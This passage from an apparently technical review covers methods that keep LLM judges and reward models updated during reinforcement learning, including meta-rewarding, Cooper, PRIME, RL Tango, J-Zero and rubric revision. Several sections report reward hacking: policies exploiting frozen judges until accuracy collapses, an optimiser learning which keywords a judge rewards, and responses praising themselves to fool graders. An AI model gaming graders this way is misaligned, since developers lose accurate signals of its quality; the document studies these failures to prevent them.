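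Wu and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with people on 580 Open Assistant responses to 190 prompts, with the responses written and ranked by people. Agreement dropped in the first round, peaked at 66.64% in the second and then fell to 62.96%, slightly below where it started. The rank correlation followed a similar path, from 0.321 at the start to 0.382 in the second round and 0.326 at the end. In the two rounds after the peak, the judge's agreement fell by almost four points while the policy's win rate rose by almost seven.

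The test set contains perhaps 600 pairs, so each agreement figure has a standard error of about two points, and the fall after the second round could be noise. The self-rewarding judge, which had no judge training in any round, also peaked in the second round, at 64.14%. Still, the figures show no lasting gain in agreement with people after four rounds of meta-rewarding. Wu and colleagues conclude that the judge's correlation with human judges improved significantly, which was true after the second round but not at the end.

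### Distribution shift or real decline?

The judge's agreement with GPT-4 kept rising after its agreement with people had peaked. In the GPT-4 test, the original Llama model wrote seven responses to each prompt, the judge picked the best and worst, and GPT-4 picked the better of those two. The test closely resembles the step that produces the policy's training pairs.

The first version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that the judge's improvement in agreement with humans didn't last and suggests distribution shift as the likely reason. The judge trains on the model's responses, but people wrote the responses in the human test. It may therefore have become worse at judging human text without becoming worse at judging the model's responses, which is its job. The 2025 version keeps the figures but omits the remark and the explanation.

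The explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. One test uses human-written responses ranked by people, while the other uses model-written responses judged by GPT-4, so a judge that had moved towards GPT-4's preferences and away from people's would produce the same pattern. Telling the two explanations apart would require human rankings of model-written responses, which Wu and colleagues did not have.

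Another problem is that each judge chose the pairs on which GPT-4 tested it, so the pairs changed from round to round. A judge that began to select for length, for example, would pick responses that differed more in length, and GPT-4 might agree with it more often because it also tends to favour longer responses. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, which used 170 fixed pairs of responses from the original Llama model, on which GPT-4 had given the same verdict in both orders. Agreement over the four rounds was 56.54, 55.05, 58.63 and 57.44%, compared with 55.95% for the original model. The standard error is nearly four points, so these figures are essentially flat. A clear improvement in judging model-written text would probably have shown up in this test.

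The meta-judge also contributed little to the final agreement on self-chosen pairs, which was 64.50% with meta-rewarding and 64.44% with self-rewarding. The difference was in the early rounds, when the self-rewarding judge fell to about 55% and the meta-rewarding judge stayed above 60%. Training on judgments seems to have prevented an early drop more than it raised the final level.

None of these tests measures live accuracy. The model-written responses all came from Llama before training, so they can't be used to measure how well the judge ranked the policy's responses in round 3 or 4. The judge was never far above chance on the fixed pairs, yet the policy improved by 14 points, which is another sign that a judge's accuracy is only weakly linked to the results of training.

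### How the meta-judge broke down

When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. When the scores were equal, the share of wins for the judgment shown first rose from 48% to 88%.

So by the second round, one could predict most of the meta-judge's verdicts from the scores and the order of the two judgments, without reading either one. Swapping the order makes most equal-score comparisons cancel out, so the remaining signal is mainly a preference for high scores. In the carpet example, C would now beat both A and B almost every time, and training on the pair would push the judge to give a mediocre response a 5.

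The position weights couldn't prevent this. They apply one correction to all comparisons, but the position bias was much stronger between judgments with equal scores (88%) than between those with different scores (56%). They also don't correct the preference for higher scores. Hiding the scores from the meta-judge might have helped, although a judgment's wording often reveals its score.

Even the initial preference of 63% was more harmful than it looks, because each judgment's rating combines about 20 comparisons, which amplifies the bias. Suppose five of the eleven judgments give a 5 and six give a 4, all are equally sound, and the comparisons are independent. A given judgment with a 5 would then get a higher rating than a given judgment with a 4 about 80% of the time.

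The loop never trained the meta-judge on its own verdicts, so its change must be a side effect of the other training. A likely explanation is that the actor, judge and meta-judge share weights, so when DPO made judgments that give high scores more probable, the model also became more likely to pick them as better in comparisons. Wu and colleagues don't test this.

The judge changed as the meta-judge's preference would suggest. Its average score for responses from the same original Llama model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 in two rounds. Because the scale stops at 5, higher scores leave less room to separate good responses from better ones. If a judge gives only 4s and 5s, and eleven scores average about 4.7, that average has a standard error of about 0.14. Two responses whose true averages are 4.6 and 4.8 would then be ranked in the wrong order roughly one time in seven.

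The judge partly offset this when it began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asks for whole points. Wu and colleagues think these scores helped to separate responses of different quality, but they still list the drift towards high scores as a limitation because it made the judge worse at telling responses apart. They also say that position bias hindered further improvement in the third round. Half of the experiment was therefore ordinary self-rewarding with length control, and it remains unclear whether a judge can keep improving through meta-judging for more than two rounds.

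### Who judges the meta-judge?

If a judge needs checking, so does a meta-judge, and adding another model to check it only moves the problem up a level. This regress matters less if the checking gets easier at each level. For example, a long proof may be hard to check from scratch, but if someone claims there is a gap in line 12, a reader can concentrate on that line.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 32 people and multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants answered a question directly. Others read two answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third group did the same with two critiques. On school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques.

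Much of this gain comes from having more people work on each question. When Wen and colleagues took a majority vote among direct answers, using about the same total effort as one critique of critiques, accuracy was already 82%. Critiques of critiques scored nine points higher than the vote, which is encouraging, but the corresponding gain was only two points on logical and numerical reasoning questions from China's civil service exam. Each task had just 64 questions.

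Language models benefited much less, and in most settings their critiques were hardly better than their first answers. In one analysis, Qwen2.5 14B received one right and one wrong answer to the same question and reached the right answer 56% of the time. It did equally well with one right and one wrong critique, and reached the right answer 52% of the time one level higher. When both inputs were wrong, it almost never reached the right answer. These models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may do better. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama in Wu's experiment was even smaller, so there was little reason to expect it to meta-judge more reliably than it judged.

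A meta-judge that shares the judge's weights probably shares its blind spots. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared biases among the main unsolved problems. One study it cites found that meta-judging was about as consistent as a single judge under bias tests, with a modest improvement in position bias.

*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025) uses several models as meta-judges and keeps only the judgments they rate highly enough. Silva and colleagues report that this raised precision on JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges, by more than 15% over the unfiltered judgments and by 8% over a single meta-judge. They tested only 350 judgments and left training a judge on the selected judgments to future research.

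### Ending the regress with expert labels

Another approach is to let people check the meta-judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their judge, which they call a verifier, lists a proof's flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the verifier learned to match their scores. But a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw, so the mathematicians also rated the verifier's written analyses. A meta-verifier learned from these ratings, and its score became part of the verifier's reward:

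reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's score

The format term is 1 if the analysis has the required form and 0 if not. The middle term is 1 if the verifier and the expert both give a proof 0.5. But if the verifier describes a flaw that doesn't exist and the meta-verifier gives its analysis a 0, the whole reward is 0. An expert's score therefore limits how far the verifier can drift towards whatever the meta-verifier scores highly, a limit that Wu's judge didn't have.

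With this reward, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself measured that quality, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly, without the analyses being better.

Later rounds relied less on people. As the policy improved, its proofs became harder to check, and Shao and colleagues used them as new training data for the verifier. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and a majority of meta-verifications had to confirm any flaw it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, that score became the proof's label. If no reported flaw was confirmed, the label was 1. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed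 well with experts' judgments but give no figures. The evidence for the policy is stronger, because mathematicians marked its best proofs. Using a lot of computation on each problem, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

### Measuring a judge over more rounds

Wu's judge peaked after two rounds, but some later judges improved for longer. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter judge of responses about images for four rounds. Its accuracy on two fixed benchmarks rose by an average of about 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later one. As the judge improved, the share of its generated training data that survived filtering grew from 19% to 43%. However, this judge trained alone and didn't have to keep up with a changing policy. *J-Zero* (2026) does train a policy alongside the judge, but takes the judge's labels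 from a different source. Its judge's average on RM-Bench, also a fixed benchmark, rose from 92.61 to 93.95.

Rewriting a judge's prompt instead of changing its weights can fail in a similar way to meta-rewarding. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of rewriting a code-quality judge's prompt, checked against 54 software repositories that experts had labelled. The people tuning the judge overfitted it to the ten cases they used for calibration instead of fitting it to human judgment in general. In the same project, an automatic optimiser had overfitted to the judge, raising its own score from 23.1% to 80.0% by learning which keywords the judge rewarded.

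## Training the judge on labels it did not produce

In meta-rewarding, the model produced all the labels for its own judge, so when the meta-judge became biased toward high scores, none of those labels counteracted the bias. A training loop can correct its judge only if some of the labels don't depend on the judge's scores.

The Bradley-Terry loss shows why. Suppose the judge gives response A a 70% chance of being better than response B, but B is really better. If the label gives A a probability p, one training step changes the judge's lead for A in proportion to

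p − the judge's own probability for A

If the label is the judge's own probability, the change is zero. If the label is the judge's verdict rounded up to 100%, the change is proportional to +0.3, and the judge becomes more confident in its mistake. A correct label from another source has p = 0, so the change is proportional to −0.7. Training on other pairs may still fix the mistake indirectly, and a judge may produce better labels if it reasons for longer than usual, but neither helps much with a mistake the judge makes every time.

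The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly describes learning from a model's own critiques as more reliable when combined with safeguards such as a different critic model or external validation.

Independent labels can come from answers a program can check, or from pairs of responses whose ranking is known from how a model produced them.

### Why train a judge when there is an answer key?

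A program can grade the policy's answers directly when there is an answer key, but it sometimes rejects correct answers, doesn't check the individual steps and can't grade tasks that have no key. A trained judge might do better on all three.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first of these problems. The paper tests Math-Verify, a program that extracts and compares mathematical answers, on about 1,100 responses. The program accepted 360 responses, of which 345 were right, and rejected the rest, of which 204 were right. Its acceptances were therefore correct 96% of the time and its rejections only 72%.

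Their judge is a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads the problem, the reference answer and the response. It learned from 58,700 responses on which Math-Verify and a language model had agreed. Each step of reinforcement learning then updates both models:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, and the judge gives each one a score between 0 and 1.
2. GRPO updates the policy on these scores.
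3. One response that Math-Verify accepts, picked at random, becomes the preferred response.
4. A language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, trying again until Math-Verify rejects the result. This becomes the rejected response.
5. The judge trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. Problems without a valid pair are skipped in this step.

Step 4 works around the program's weakness. If the pairs had included the policy's own rejected responses, more than a quarter of those responses might have been right answers labeled "wrong".

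With a frozen judge, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from about 55% to 29%. (Hong and colleagues report the final average as 38.91%, but their five scores average 29.17%.) Around step 120, the judge's scores jumped to almost 1.0 while accuracy on one of the benchmarks dropped sharply. With the updated judge, the scores stayed around 0.5 and the policy's average accuracy reached 58.0%.

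The two judges had nearly the same accuracy on a fixed test, yet they produced policies 29 points apart. Before reinforcement learning, the judge scored 89.4% on VerifyBench, a benchmark for answer checking. While it trained alongside the policy, its score stayed within half a point of 89.7%.

Math-Verify was less accurate than either, at 79.9%, yet using it directly as the reward gave a good policy, with an average of 57.5%. This is probably because it rarely accepted wrong answers, passing just 15 of the 549 in the test. Rejecting a right answer wastes a learning opportunity, but the policy can exploit only wrong answers that get high scores.

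The updated judge beat Math-Verify by only half a point, and by the same margin with a Llama policy. A difference this small might not appear in another training run. Updating the judge mainly prevented a collapse that developers could also have avoided by rewarding the policy with Math-Verify alone.

Hong and colleagues think the judge closes off exploits as the policy finds them. However, both responses in each training pair derive from a solution that Math-Verify accepted, so the judge doesn't train directly on the responses that exploited it. The judge may instead be harder to exploit simply because it keeps changing. *Reward Engine* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach for AI agents. It tests its judge on counterexamples and repairs it before use, then freezes it during use.

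### Learning to judge steps from final answers

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong. Labelling each step would, but people would have to label new solutions every time the policy changed. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that avoids this labelling because its judge learns from final outcomes alone to reward individual tokens.

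The judge is a language model that starts as a copy of the policy. Its reward for a token compares the probability it gives that token with the probability from a frozen reference model:

token reward = β × log(judge's probability / reference model's probability)

The sum of the token rewards, r, is the score for the whole response, and σ(r) is the judge's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The loss is −log σ(r) if the answer is right and −log(1 − σ(r)) if it is wrong. Suppose a response has 400 tokens and the judge gives each one 1.1 times the probability that the reference model does. With β = 0.05, the value Cui and colleagues used, r is 1.9 and the estimated chance of a right answer is 87%.

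Because the total is a sum of token rewards, the judge can fit the outcomes only by raising the rewards of tokens that tend to occur in right answers and lowering the others. This spreads each response's single label across its tokens. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of judge, found that also training it on step labels did not improve it further.

In each round of PRIME, the policy generates four responses to each of 256 problems. PRIME grades mathematics responses against an answer key and code by the share of tests it passes. It then drops problems that are too easy or too hard, updates the judge on the remaining responses, and trains the policy on both the outcome and the token rewards. Training the judge requires no labels beyond those already needed to train the policy.

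After 240 steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, while one trained on outcomes alone averaged 36.9%. The 36.9% is also the baseline for a frozen judge, because a PRIME judge frozen at its starting point would be identical to the reference model. All its token rewards would then be zero, and only the outcomes would train the policy.

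Cui and colleagues also tried a judge that they had already trained on extra responses. The policy did worse with this judge, whether they froze it or kept updating it, than with one that began as a plain copy of the policy. This may be because the extra responses differed from those the policy produced during training.

This kind of judge may depend more than others on fresh data. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a follow-up that tries to make such token rewards more faithful, cites evidence that they generalise worse than an ordinary reward model's output when the text changes, possibly because they rely on superficial cues in individual tokens. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) also notes that they can fit the training data well but often generalise poorly. Constant updates can compensate for this on problems with answer keys, but not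 on tasks that never supply a label.

### A judge that learns by reinforcement

*RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, uses a judge that writes its verdicts in words. The judge reads a problem and the policy's solution, but not the answer key. It comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The judge's reward is 1 if that final verdict matches the answer key and 0 if not, plus a smaller reward for following the format. The step verdicts have no labels, but the hope is that the judge has to check the steps properly to get the final verdict right.

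The policy learns from the answer key and the step verdicts together. In a solution with K steps, each step earns 1/K if the judge marks it correct and −1/K if not, so the policy can't gain just by adding steps. In the main experiments, the weight of the step verdicts starts at 10% and later falls to 0.1%, which limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting the judge.

Most solutions were wrong early in training, and the judge collapsed into calling all of them wrong. The remedy was to weight right and wrong solutions by the inverse square root of their numbers. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one, and the right ones' share of the total weight rises from a tenth to a quarter.

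Both models have 7 billion parameters, but the judge starts from a general Qwen model that is weaker at mathematics than the policy's specialised one. The judge trains for 40 warm-up steps, after which the policy takes three training steps for every one the judge takes. With GRPO, average accuracy on five competition-level mathematics benchmarks was 46.1% after 200 policy steps, compared with 37.0% for training on the answer key alone. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but accuracy also rose by about seven points on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which have many more problems.

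The policy matched in 60 steps what GRPO alone reached in 200. The judge had also been trained for about 60 steps by then, so the reduction in total training is smaller than the drop from 200 steps to 60.

The table compares the three methods' average benchmark accuracies. PRIME and RL Tango combine the judge with the answer key, while Cooper trains the policy only on the judge's scores.

| | Answer key only | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
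|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, Qwen 1.5B | 57.5% | 29.2% | 58.0% |
| Cooper, Llama 1B | 42.2% | 24.8% | 42.7% |
| PRIME, Qwen 7B | 36.9% | 36.9% (equivalent) | 41.0% |
| RL Tango, Qwen 7B | 37.0% | – | 46.1% |

The rows use different benchmarks and training data, so we can't use them to rank the methods. *RL Tango* does compare its method with PRIME on the same training data and reports better results at 200 steps.

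Its comparison with a frozen judge uses a much simpler task, in which two 1.5-billion-parameter models join the last letters of several words. The results appear as curves, without exact figures. With a frozen judge, the policy made no progress for the first 20 steps. It began to improve as the weight of the judge's verdicts fell, but finished below a policy trained without a judge. With a frozen policy, the judge improved at first and then levelled off.

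This experiment shows that a bad judge is worse than no judge, but it is weak evidence for keeping a good judge up to date. The frozen judge was inaccurate from the start, so the comparison mixes the benefit of training a judge at all with the benefit of continuing to train it. Freezing a judge after it became accurate would have separated the two.

*RL Tango* also tracks the judge's F1 score on the policy's solutions during training, which is close to live accuracy. The score rose steadily, but part of the rise could come from the policy getting more solutions right. An ordinary F1 score combines the share of accepted solutions that are right with the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. A judge that always accepts 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones has an F1 score of 0.71 when 30% of the solutions are right, but 0.85 when 70% are. The Matthews correlation that Kenton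 and colleagues used is less sensitive to changes in the share of right solutions.

ProcessBench, a fixed test of finding errors in solutions to mathematics problems, gives clearer evidence that training on final answers can improve the judging of steps. RL Tango's judge scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size. A mathematics model with 72 billion parameters scored 45.5, but RL Tango's judge beat it on the two hardest of the benchmark's four parts.

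### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Finding a wrong step is still a mathematical skill, and practice on checkable tasks may not help a model judge essays or advice at all. Moonshot AI relied on this kind of skill carrying over when it trained Kimi K2. According to the company's Kimi website, the model acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing a research report, where no program can check the result.

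*Kimi K2*, Nain's summary of the technical report, describes the procedure. The critic first learns from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. The model then answers a wide range of prompts, and the critic compares the answers in pairs, using several rubrics. During reinforcement learning, the critic keeps training on the policy's latest responses to prompts whose correct outcomes are known.

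Some skills should transfer. Practice at finding errors in a confident but wrong proof may help a judge notice a confident but unsupported claim in a report. Checking each requirement in a coding task resembles checking whether a response follows a long list of instructions. But Lin and colleagues' results suggest that part of a judge's accuracy in mathematics comes from being able to solve the problem. That ability is of little use in deciding which of two condolence letters is kinder.

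The refresh also covers only part of what the policy writes, because the critic gets reliable labels for the policy's latest proofs but not for its latest essays. If the policy learns a style of essay that the critic overrates, more training on proofs may not correct the mistake. The critic's accuracy on checkable tasks would stay high, which might give developers false confidence in it.

Kimi K2's benchmark results can't show whether training the critic on checkable tasks helps it judge open-ended responses, because they also depend on the model's data, architecture and other training. A direct test would train one critic on checkable tasks, keep a second one frozen, and compare both critics' rankings of the current policy's open-ended responses with human rankings.

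Another way to extend the approach is to use the training method without answer keys. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Self-Principled Critique Tuning, in which a judge writes principles and critiques for a task, and rule-based reinforcement learning improves its verdicts. Writing-Zero adapts the procedure to creative writing. There too, a rule can check whether a verdict matches a label, but the label presumably has to come from someone's preference.

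For AI agents, the outcome of a task can supply labels even when the judge's criteria concern behaviour along the way. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) uses reports of failed and successful runs to write new criteria meant to identify behaviour that separates the two.

### Labels from how a response was made

On tasks that have no checkable outcome, developers can sometimes arrange for one response to be worse than another. Researchers at Meta used this idea in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024). A model rewrites an instruction into a similar one and answers the new version, and that answer becomes the worse response to the original instruction. For the question about getting red wine out of a carpet, the model might explain how to get it out of a cotton shirt. The advice could be excellent for a shirt but unsuitable for a carpet, which can't go in a washing machine. The judge then compares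 the responses in each pair, and its correct verdicts become its training data.

The label can also come from who wrote the response. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a method that updates the reward each round to separate expert demonstrations from the behaviour of all past policies, then trains the policy against the new reward. These labels are useful as long as the experts are better than the policy. Once the policy matches the experts, the judge can fit the labels only by finding differences unrelated to quality.

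Both methods need material from outside, either instructions or demonstrations. *J-Zero* (August 2026), by Chu, Jeon and colleagues at KAIST and Google DeepMind, produces its training tasks and preference pairs inside the loop. It trains three models:

- The task-writer invents requests, mostly open-ended ones such as writing an email or planning a trip.
- The solver answers them and is the policy whose quality matters.
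- The judge is a reward model that scores the answers.

In the main experiments, the task-writer and solver start from the same 4- or 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The judge starts from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had already trained on preference data. "Zero data" in the method's full name therefore applies to the loop but not to the judge's earlier training.

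Each round has four stages:

1. The task-writer trains for five steps with the judge frozen. Its reward is one minus the solver's average score on a task, less a penalty for repeating similar tasks.
2. The task-writer produces a large pool of tasks, and the solver answers each several times. The tasks whose answers differ most in score go on to the next stage.
3. The solver trains on them for 15 steps with GRPO, using the judge's scores as its reward.
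4. The judge trains for eight steps on new preference pairs from tasks held back from the earlier stages.

The second stage helps to avoid score saturation, though it can't tell real differences in quality from noise in the judge's scores.

Half of the judge's training pairs compare the solver's answer with the task-writer's answer to the same task. The solver's answer always counts as better, since only the solver has trained to answer tasks well. For the other half, the task-writer divides the task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the task-writer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer to the whole task.

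One published example is a request to plan a week-long trip to Paris for a family with two children. The subtasks are to find transport from New York, choose hotels, plan the days, suggest restaurants, and put everything in the requested format. A small model may omit one of these when it answers all at once but manage each separately.

The judge trains on both kinds of pair with the Bradley-Terry loss, which teaches it to rank the solver's direct answers above the task-writer's answers and below the combined answers. The pairs with the task-writer's answers cover quality the solver has already passed, while the pairs with combined answers are meant to prepare the judge for answers better than the solver can yet write directly.

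### What unfreezing the judge achieved

The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter solver. "Verifiable" is an average over mathematics, general reasoning and instructions that a program can check. "Unverifiable" is an average over AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and a creative-writing test, all of which use language models as judges.

| | Verifiable | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.91 | 9.58 |
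| 8B judge, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8B judge, trained on solver and task-writer pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| 8B judge, trained on combined-answer pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| 8B judge, trained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3B judge, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B judge, trained on both | 52.62 | 22.33 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter judge added 1.66 points on verifiable tasks and 4.44 on unverifiable ones. With the judge frozen, the policy still achieved about four-fifths of the total gain over the starting model on verifiable tasks and three-fifths on unverifiable ones.

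For the first three rounds, the solver did about as well with the frozen judge as with the updated one. After that, its progress stalled with the frozen judge, but with the updated judge it kept improving until the experiment ended after ten rounds. R-Zero, which rewards answers by majority vote, and G-Zero are similar methods without a trained judge, and both peaked in the second round.

Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. That limit would explain a plateau better than it would explain the kind of exploitation that made accuracy collapse in Cooper. But the solver trained for only 150 steps in total, with a KL penalty coefficient ten times Cooper's, so exploitation may have had less chance to develop.

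The size of the gain on unverifiable tasks is uncertain. Replacing the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge with a frozen 3-billion-parameter one raised the average on these tasks by 3.2 points, nearly as much as training the larger judge did. Training the smaller judge still helped, so the benefit is more likely to be real, but the choice of judge evidently also matters a great deal.

The starting model also matters. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions, and the full method raised its average score on unverifiable tasks only from 16.97 to 17.32. The Qwen base models hadn't had this training, and about two-thirds of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain on these tasks came from AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following. J-Zero may therefore be better at turning a base model into a competent assistant than at improving one that already is.

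The judge's small gain on RM-Bench, 1.34 points over ten rounds, came mostly from hard pairs, in which the better response has a plainer style than the worse one. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell slightly. The chat score improved by 3.70 points, mathematics by 1.24 and code by 0.34. The gain on hard pairs is encouraging because a judge whose scores depend less on style is harder for the policy to exploit.

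### How often J-Zero's labels were right

J-Zero labels pairs of answers using assumptions about how answers from different sources compare. To test these assumptions, Chu and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 the pairs from each round in both orders and discarded ties.

Claude preferred the solver's answer to the task-writer's in 87.9% of pairs in the first round, but that figure later fell to about 66%. Chu and colleagues attribute the drop to harder tasks, on which both models struggle and produce answers closer in quality.

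The combined answers were at first much worse than the solver's direct answers. Claude preferred them only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so nearly four in five labels were wrong. Their win rate passed 50% only in the fourth round and later reached about 70 to 80%. Dividing a task into parts helps little if the solver can't do the parts, and a weak model may also combine the parts badly.

Because each kind supplies half of the pairs, only about 55% of the labels were right in the first round, barely better than chance. By the later rounds, about 70% were right, similar to the agreement between human annotators. The frozen judge may have kept pace for three rounds because the solver had not yet outgrown it, but also because the updated judge had little to learn from such poor labels. An obvious improvement to try would be leaving out the combined answers until the fourth round.

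Errors in these labels are also more dangerous than random noise, because the winner always has the same origin. The judge can therefore reduce its loss by recognising where an answer came from instead of judging its quality. If combined answers tend to have more headings, for example, the judge may learn to reward headings. The judge sees only about 500 pairs per round, which probably limits this effect.

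The labels also aren't fully independent of the judge. They don't use its scores directly, but the solver has trained to maximise those scores. If the judge overrates padding, the solver will learn to pad its answers more than the task-writer does, and the judge will then train on labels that mark the padded answers as better. Claude's verdicts and the gain on RM-Bench's hard pairs suggest that this effect didn't dominate here, though it might become stronger in a longer run.

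Chu and colleagues also used benchmarks from outside the loop to decide when to stop. They ended training once the average on either group of benchmarks began to fall, and reported the last checkpoint before the decline. This did little to inflate the main run's results, since that run was still improving after ten rounds, but developers without suitable benchmarks would need another way to choose a stopping point. No policy had more than 8 billion parameters, and the method remains untested on models that write long chains of reasoning.

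Chu and colleagues also don't report the judge's live accuracy, although they had the data to measure it. Claude had already compared pairs of answers from every round, and the researchers used its verdicts to check the labels. Comparing those verdicts with the rankings of the frozen and updated judges would have shown whether the updated judge was better at judging the answers the solver was writing by then.

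## Scoring rubrics that are revised as the policy changes

J-Zero and the other methods in the previous section update the judge's weights. When a judge grades responses against a rubric, developers can instead keep its weights fixed and change its scores by revising the criteria in its prompt. They can also read a revised rubric, which they can't do with a reward model's new weights.

Each prompt usually has its own rubric, and each criterion has a weight. A language model grades the response on each criterion, typically 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and

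score = (sum of weight × grade over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria that describe flaws have negative weights, so a response with the flaw loses points.

### When every response meets every criterion

Suppose the rubric for the earlier question about red wine on a carpet gives two points for advice to blot the stain, two for naming a suitable cleaner and one for suggesting a test on a hidden patch. Early in training, four responses might score 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so GRPO can reinforce those above the group's average and discourage those below it. Later, four new responses all meet the three criteria and score 1.0. None is above or below the average, so the policy learns nothing from this prompt, even though one response also recommends bleach, which can ruin a wool carpet.

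Adding the criterion "recommends bleach", with a weight of −2, lowers the fourth response's score to 0.6. GRPO then gives that response an advantage of −1.73 and each of the three sound responses an advantage of +0.58.

A worthless criterion would restore a difference too. Suppose two of the four responses open with a greeting, and the new criterion gives them a tenth of a point for it. The scores are now 1.0 and 0.98, but GRPO divides by the spread, which turns them into +1 and −1, the same as if the greeting were worth ten points. When the responses tie on the other criteria, a small weight no longer limits a criterion's influence. Whoever revises the rubric therefore has to make sure that the new criterion rewards better responses, and checking that it separates the responses isn't enough to show this.

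### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts from human-written rubrics, with about 10 criteria per prompt for general requests and 18 for expert science questions. Such rubrics mostly describe what a good response contains, and their writers can't foresee every trick that raises a response's score without improving it. One known trick is self-praise, in which a response includes the claim that its advice is the most relevant and the grader scores it as if that were true.

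Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight responses to a prompt. A comparison model, either the starting policy or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares them in pairs, one response from each model, and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria.
3. After a language model has merged duplicates, about eight new criteria remain.
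4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's responses on the human and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, the distance between the ideal policy update and the actual one is at most a constant times the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The bound assumes that every criterion in the rubric is part of true quality. Adding the greeting criterion would not reduce the missing weight, and it would introduce an error that the bound does not account for.

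A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy had an AlpacaEval win rate of 46.4% when trained with the human rubrics alone and 55.0% with added criteria. Response length may account for much of that difference, since the length-controlled rates were 28.0% and 30.4%, compared with 28.2% for the untrained model. On held-out prompts with human-written rubrics, the average score rose from 61.0 to 63.2 for general requests and from 39.2 to 41.5 for expert questions.

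Most of the held-out gain didn't require tracking changes in the policy. When o3-mini wrote extra criteria after reading single responses from the starting model, the scores were 62.9 and 40.9. But this simpler method reached only 48.1% on AlpacaEval, so comparisons with the current policy's responses seem to have mattered more there.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used revised rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes long answers with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and writes criteria that apply throughout training. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's current answers and the material the policy found, then adds a few criteria for strengths or flaws that the rubric misses. After grading, the method drops any added criterion on which all answers got the same grade.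 Of the remaining added criteria, it keeps those whose grades have the highest standard deviation, up to a fixed number.

This rule selects criteria by how well they separate the answers. If a share p of the answers meets a criterion graded 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), which is largest when exactly half of them do. Suppose one of eight answers invents a source and four use headings. A criterion about invented sources has a standard deviation of 0.33, and one about headings has 0.5, so if there is room for only one, the rule keeps the headings criterion. Dropping a criterion that every answer meets is also risky, because nothing then penalises the policy if later answers fail it. The permanent criteria are exempt from the rule, so they avoid both problems.

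The method worked as intended in a small demonstration. The policy trained on a single request for a survey article, starting from a rubric with one weak criterion, and some of its responses contained irrelevant Python code. Revising the rubric added a penalty for this, and code became rarer than in a run with the original rubric.

In the main experiment, reinforcement learning raised the agent's average on four long-answer benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Revising the rubrics accounts for a modest part of this gain. Without the added criteria, the average on three of the benchmarks was up to two points lower, though the gap widened during training. The agent also improved without a stronger grader. When Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, both wrote the criteria and graded the answers, the average rose by 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models in those roles.

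### RACE: training the rubric writer when scores saturate

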